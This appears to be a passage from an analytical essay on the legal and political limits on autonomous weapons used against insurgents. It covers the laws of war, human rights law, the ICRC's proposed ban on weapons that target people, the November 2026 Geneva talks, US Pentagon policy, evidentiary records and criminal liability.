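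I find the second reading more convincing for small campaigns. Researchers told every respondent in the experiments about the civilian deaths, but in Somalia the American military stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, and the number of strikes reached a record the next year. Autonomous weapons could leave the public with even less information. The drones that Ukraine reportedly tested near Bakhmut did not send back video. In a large war with many journalists present, however, a mistake by a machine might well cause the outrage that the experiments predict.

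### Governments without elections, and wars at home

A government that doesn't depend on votes can ignore disapproval more easily. In a 2018 poll of 26 countries, 61% of respondents opposed fully autonomous weapons, as did 59% of those in Russia (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Eight years after the poll, Russia was apparently using experimental drones of this kind in Ukraine. Support in China was higher than in most of the other countries, though people there may be careful about what they tell pollsters about the army.

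Authoritarian governments still worry about losing soldiers. During the first war in Chechnya, in the mid-1990s, Russian mothers travelled to the front to bring their sons home, and their protests embarrassed the Kremlin. Conscripts' families can put pressure on a government even without an election. Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore remove one of the few forms of public pressure that an authoritarian government has reason to fear, while a democratic government would still face courts, an opposition and a freer press.

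When a state fights rebels at home, its weapons endanger its own citizens, who can be helped by their citizenship and may be able to vote. In 2008 Colombians learned that soldiers had murdered young men and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat, and the government dismissed 27 members of the army, including three generals. The victims' mothers lived near the capital and could speak to the national press in Spanish. Afghan and Somali mothers don't have the same access to the press in Washington.

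But rebels often come from a region or minority that the rest of the country distrusts, and a majority may then support harsh methods against them. In the 2018 poll, opposition to autonomous weapons was lowest in India, at 37%, and Israel, at 41%, both of which have fought insurgents for decades. Brazil and Japan were the only other countries below 50%, and Japan has no insurgency, so the poll is at most weak evidence that fighting insurgents lowers opposition. Still, being able to vote does little to protect a small minority if most other voters want the weapons used against it.

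## Which laws and policies limit autonomous weapons used against insurgents?

A minority that most voters distrust has to rely on the law for protection. Apart from the treaties on mines, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but general rules already limit how a state may use these weapons against rebels. In November 2026, governments again failed to agree to negotiate stricter rules.

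### What already binds a state that fights rebels

Most of the detailed treaty law on warfare applies only between states. In an internal armed conflict, a state must follow Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which protects people who take no part in the fighting or have stopped fighting. It must also follow customary law, which includes distinction, proportionality and precautions. The Second Additional Protocol of 1977 adds some rules, such as a ban on ordering that there be no survivors. The protocol applies only if the rebels control territory, and the United States, Israel and India have not ratified it.

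The laws of war make it difficult to send an autonomous weapon into a village lawfully. The ICRC argues that a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage separately for each strike, unless the strikes serve a single limited purpose, such as destroying an air-defence system. On this view, an officer who launches 50 drones over a district can't count the defeat of the insurgency as the advantage. Before knowing who will be killed, the officer has to justify each strike by what that one death would achieve.

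An army must also take precautions when it uses an autonomous weapon. The ICRC holds that the law may require the army to use a remotely operated drone instead if the drone could do the same job and its operator could call off the attack. This would often be the case against insurgents who can't jam the drone's radio link. But the duty covers only feasible precautions, so a state that had dismissed its drone crews to save money might argue that it had no alternative.

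#### Reviews before a weapon enters service

The First Additional Protocol requires its members to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified it, but its own policy has required legal reviews since the 1970s. A reviewer has to consider how the army expects to use the weapon. A drone that passed a review for use on an emptied front line, like the one near Bakhmut, would need another review before it could search a district where 1% of adults are insurgents.

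The ICRC adds that changes to how a weapon selects targets require a new review, so an army that retrained its recognition software every week might need weekly reviews. If a weapon kept learning after launch, so that nobody could predict what it would attack, the ICRC would probably consider it indiscriminate by nature and therefore already illegal.

Weapons reviews are a good way to stop a bad weapon early, but the reviewers work for the government that wants it. Governments seldom publish the results, and outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer saw realistic tests or only the manufacturer's claims.

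### Human rights law on a state's own territory

A government that fights rebels at home also has human rights obligations to the people who live there, which apply alongside the law of war during an armed conflict. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the law of war determines which killings in hostilities are arbitrary. Human rights law adds duties to plan operations with care (which Russia failed to do at Katyr-Yurt), to investigate suspicious deaths and to give detainees a hearing.

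Law-enforcement rules apply when the violence never amounts to an armed conflict, or when the government is policing a town it firmly controls. These rules almost never allow a machine to kill on its own, because a match with a stored profile doesn't establish that a killing is strictly necessary to protect life. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) concludes that using autonomous weapons against people in policing would probably be incompatible with human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee, whose views carry weight but do not bind governments, had gone further in 2018, saying that states should not put autonomous weapons into operation, in war or peace, unless they have established that using them respects the right to life.

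The protection also depends on access to a court. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. If Russian aircraft bombed a village like Katyr-Yurt today, the families could not take their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which heard Isayeva's.

### The ICRC's proposal to ban weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a new treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. An ICRC official quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) stressed that it was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons. For the others, it proposes limits on targets, area, duration and number of strikes.

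The ICRC's draft would ban systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The first part of this wording comes from the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The draft also covers any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons", which seems meant to include weapons that use cameras and face recognition.

One of the ICRC's reasons for seeking limits on autonomous weapons is that surrender is hard to recognise. Belgium and France, for example, treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC also expects that police would eventually use autonomous weapons built for war, and that armed groups would get hold of them. Its model for the limits is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 before any army had used such weapons in battle.

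It may be too late to follow that model, because Ukraine and Russia have apparently already used autonomous weapons that killed people. The mine ban is a closer but less encouraging precedent. The number of mine victims fell greatly after 1997, but the largest military powers never joined the treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear Russia.

#### What the ban would mean for killing and arresting insurgents

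The table applies the ICRC's proposals to machines that a government might send against insurgents.

| Machine | Likely result under the proposals |
|---|---|
| A drone that attacks anyone whose face matches a list | Banned, because its target profile represents a person |
| A drone that attacks pickup trucks of a type insurgents drive | Not allowed, because autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature |
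| A gun that shoots down insurgents' rockets | Allowed within limits on area, time and supervision |
| An unarmed robot that finds a suspect and orders him to stop | Outside the ban, because it applies no force |
| An armed robot whose operator decides on each use of force | Outside the ban, because it is not an autonomous weapon |
| A robot that gives an electric shock to anyone who matches a profile | Probably banned, although the shock is not meant to kill |

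The proposals would therefore ban machines from killing insurgents on sight. Insurgents own few tanks, radars or warships, so the limit on other targets would also rule out most autonomous attacks on their property. Machines used for arrests could still find, warn and follow suspects, as long as a person decided whether to use force.

A manufacturer could try to avoid the ban by claiming that its machine targets rifles, not the people holding them. That claim is unconvincing if the machine fires when it detects a person carrying a rifle. It would be more plausible for a device that destroyed an unattended mortar, which is military by nature.

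### Two replies to the ban

Kevin Jon Heller, who also disputed Goodman's duty to capture, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and does what he has decided to do. Heller and Arkin both point out that real people jump to conclusions under stress and act out of anger. Heller concludes that machines could follow the law of war better than people do, and that arguments based on the special qualities of human judgement don't justify a ban.

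The crew in Uruzgan made their mistake even though they were safe and had hours to watch, which supports Heller's argument. But software also depends on human judgement, because people choose who goes on the list, which examples the software learns from and how high to set the threshold. If those people are biased or careless, the machine repeats their mistake at every match. Heller's argument is a good reason to compare machines with real soldiers, but it doesn't show that any existing machine would do better in a village.

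Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, object to a ban on different grounds in "Out of the Loop" (2013). They distinguish a weapon that is unlawful in itself from an unlawful use of a lawful weapon. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a military target or control its effects, and autonomy doesn't necessarily cause either problem. A machine that can't tell soldiers from civilians might still be lawful against tanks in an empty desert or warships far from shipping lanes. They also argue that someone would be responsible for an autonomous weapon's attacks, because a person decides to launch it.

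Schmitt and Thurnher's examples have little to do with counterinsurgency, and the ICRC's proposal would also allow autonomous attacks on tanks and warships. They disagree with the ICRC about places such as a remote insurgent camp where no civilians live. Schmitt and Thurnher would let a military lawyer approve an autonomous attack there, whereas the ICRC would forbid it. The ban would be a military disadvantage in that case, but a fairly small one wherever a remotely operated drone could attack the same camp. A clear ban is also easier to enforce than a rule that requires each army to judge honestly whether a camp is empty of civilians.

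### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) worked on possible rules from 2024 to 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down", but adds that a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules.

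Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's review conference start such negotiations in November. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported on the opening day that the US and Russia looked set to resist. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", while conceding that others might view it less favourably.

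Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol, but that the wording was weakened overnight later that week. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him. But the agreed outcome matches his account, and activists quoted by ABC News also blamed Russia and the United States.

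#### Internal conflicts and policing

The experts' drafts are the best guide to whom the instrument might protect, because the November decision does not settle its contents. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, affirms that the law of war governs all weapons in internal conflicts as well as wars between states. It requires states to investigate incidents that may have broken that law. It also covers autonomous weapons that only injure people, so a government couldn't avoid the rules by using rubber bullets.

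The draft contains no rules for policing. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to internal armed conflicts for states that accepted it, but not to riots and other violence below that level. A new protocol could apply more widely if every member agreed, which seems unlikely after November. The police could therefore still face no specific rules on autonomous weapons, although human rights law would apply to them.

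The December draft said that states "should", among other measures, restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would have excluded people as targets. The restriction would have mattered most in a counterinsurgency, but the experts dropped it from their next report, well before the diplomats argued over the word "negotiate". In August 2026 the ICRC complained that the restriction had disappeared and that the report contained no ban on targeting people.

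States that want a treaty could write one in another forum without Russia and the United States, as states did with anti-personnel mines. The treaty would bind only the states that joined. It might still discourage manufacturers and allies, but it would not directly limit American strikes in Somalia or Russian operations in the Caucasus.

### National rules

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer may satisfy this requirement by deciding when, where and against what kind of target to activate the weapon, without approving each target.

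Under that version, most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, whether the weapon has passed realistic tests and whether operators can understand it. Some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt, but only if they target objects. The directive would not forbid a drone that hunted insurgents, but it would require both approvals. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

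A directive is easier to change than a treaty or a statute, because the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has required the Pentagon to notify it of changes within 30 days, so legislators can object, but they have no automatic power to stop a change.

Other governments have made looser commitments. In 2022 Britain opposed weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that leaves open how much involvement is enough. The same year, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate and able to evolve on their own. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover weapons that can be stopped after launch.

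#### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, a year after the American military mistook civilians in Kabul for a threat and killed ten of them, including seven children, in a drone strike. The plan created a centre to study such mistakes, put specialists into the regional commands and called for staff who would challenge a mistaken identification before an attack. Such staff might have made sure the commander in Uruzgan heard about the children there. With an autonomous weapon, specialists would have to raise their doubts earlier, when officers choose the target profile and the search area.

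In 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close the programme's offices and cut its staff. Congress had required the centre by law in 2022, which made it harder to abolish but didn't ensure that commanders would follow its advice. The directive on autonomous weapons relies on someone in the department being able to judge the risk to civilians. Without such experts, officials can still sign the required approvals, but they would know less about that risk.

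### The Yemen report

In a 2026 report, the Pentagon admitted that two American strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians. These were presumably the April 2025 attacks on the Ras Isa fuel port and on a detention centre for African migrants in Saada. The Houthis, the rebel movement that controls much of Yemen, had reported similar numbers of deaths from those attacks. The admission is remarkable because the military had acknowledged so few civilian deaths in Somalia.

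This case shows that an official review can confirm a high death toll, even when an enemy announced it first and the review embarrasses the government. Relatives can cite the finding, and members of Congress can ask what went wrong. But a government can accept the number of deaths without accepting that the attacks were unlawful. The military was also reviewing its own conduct, and its report could not by itself convict anyone or compensate a family.

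The Yemen strikes were unusually hard to overlook because they killed an average of at least 70 civilians each. If autonomous drones killed 140 farmers one at a time in remote valleys, investigators would face 140 separate cases, many with one frightened witness or none. Each victim could be recorded as an insurgent. A weapon that kills fewer people per attack could therefore make mistaken killings harder to count, even if there were fewer of them.

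### What machine records could prove

A well-designed autonomous weapon could leave better evidence than a soldier's memory. It could store the images it recorded, the target profile, its reported certainty and the name of the officer who activated it. If the weapon shot a shepherd, investigators could check whether he had raised his hands and whether the software had classified his stick as a rifle. The experts' report that the ICRC discussed in August 2026 calls for such weapons to be traceable and explainable.

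These records would not show whether a man with a rifle was an insurgent or a village guard, so investigators would still have to talk to his neighbours. A one-way drone also destroys its memory when it explodes. If jamming has cut its link, nobody receives the last images, and as Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes, it may be impossible to establish what the drone saw or attacked. An army could at least keep a copy of the software, the target profile and the launch orders at its base. Investigators could then rerun the software on similar scenes to estimate how often it makes such errors.

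The army would normally control those files too, and it could classify or delete them. The American military could not establish whether Maven helped find the target of the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A duty to preserve the records would be most useful if an outside body, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, could demand them.

### Who would be liable

Prosecutors can't put a machine on trial, so they have to find a person who committed a crime. The usual doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply because it holds commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates, and a drone can't commit a crime. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the commander's decision to launch the drone was criminal.

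Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that prosecution will seldom succeed, because international criminal law requires intent connected with a specific attack. The people who launched the drone in Zaporizhzhia had chosen propane tanks as a type of target, not the three civilians who died. A commander is unlikely to be prosecuted when an unmonitored weapon kills someone unforeseeably.

But commanders can sometimes foresee these deaths. In the earlier example, 99 of the 189 people the system flagged were civilians. If the weapon attacked ten of them at random, the chance that all ten were insurgents would be less than 1 in 1,000. Even with the 10% error rate that officers reported for Lavender, the chance that 50 targets included no mistakes would be about 0.5%. A commander who had read those test results could hardly claim that he did not expect to kill a civilian.

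A commander who never saw any tests has a better excuse, which creates an incentive to avoid testing. Mandatory weapons reviews are the obvious remedy. If the law requires testing, failing to test becomes part of the case against the people responsible.

Knowing that an autonomous weapon will kill some civilians may not be enough to convict the commander who uses it. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, but the commander can reply that he was aiming at insurgents. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal sometimes inferred from indiscriminate fire that a commander had meant to hit civilians, and a prosecutor could try the same argument about an autonomous weapon. The ICC statute makes launching a clearly disproportionate attack a separate crime only in wars between states, so that charge isn't available in a war between a state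 and insurgents.

The state remains responsible for what its weapons do, and a victim need not prove that any particular officer had a guilty mind. But it is hard to find a court that will hear the claim. American law, for instance, bars most claims by foreigners for harm caused by combat abroad, and it often protects a manufacturer that built a weapon to the government's specifications. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the experts' report for assigning no responsibility to the companies that make the systems, and wants a treaty to make them liable. Manufacturers can find a software fault more easily than a lieutenant can. But if they carried all the liability, an officer who sent a working weapon into a crowded market would not be held liable.

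### Insurgents and governments beyond reach

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel do not belong to the International Criminal Court. The court can still prosecute their soldiers for crimes on the territory of a member such as Afghanistan, but only if it can arrest them. In 2021 its prosecutor set aside the investigation of American forces in Afghanistan to concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State. Prosecution therefore depends mainly on national courts, but the governments most likely to abuse autonomous weapons at home often control their courts.

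The law of war binds insurgents too, but they can't join a treaty, and they have no legal department to review their drones. Parts like those in the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia are cheap, so a treaty among governments won't stop insurgents from getting them. Some armed groups accept limits if they want recognition or local support. Dozens have signed pledges against anti-personnel mines with Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation. A similar pledge on autonomous weapons would not need Russian or American consent, but it would be hard to verify, because a software update may be enough to make a remotely operated drone autonomous.
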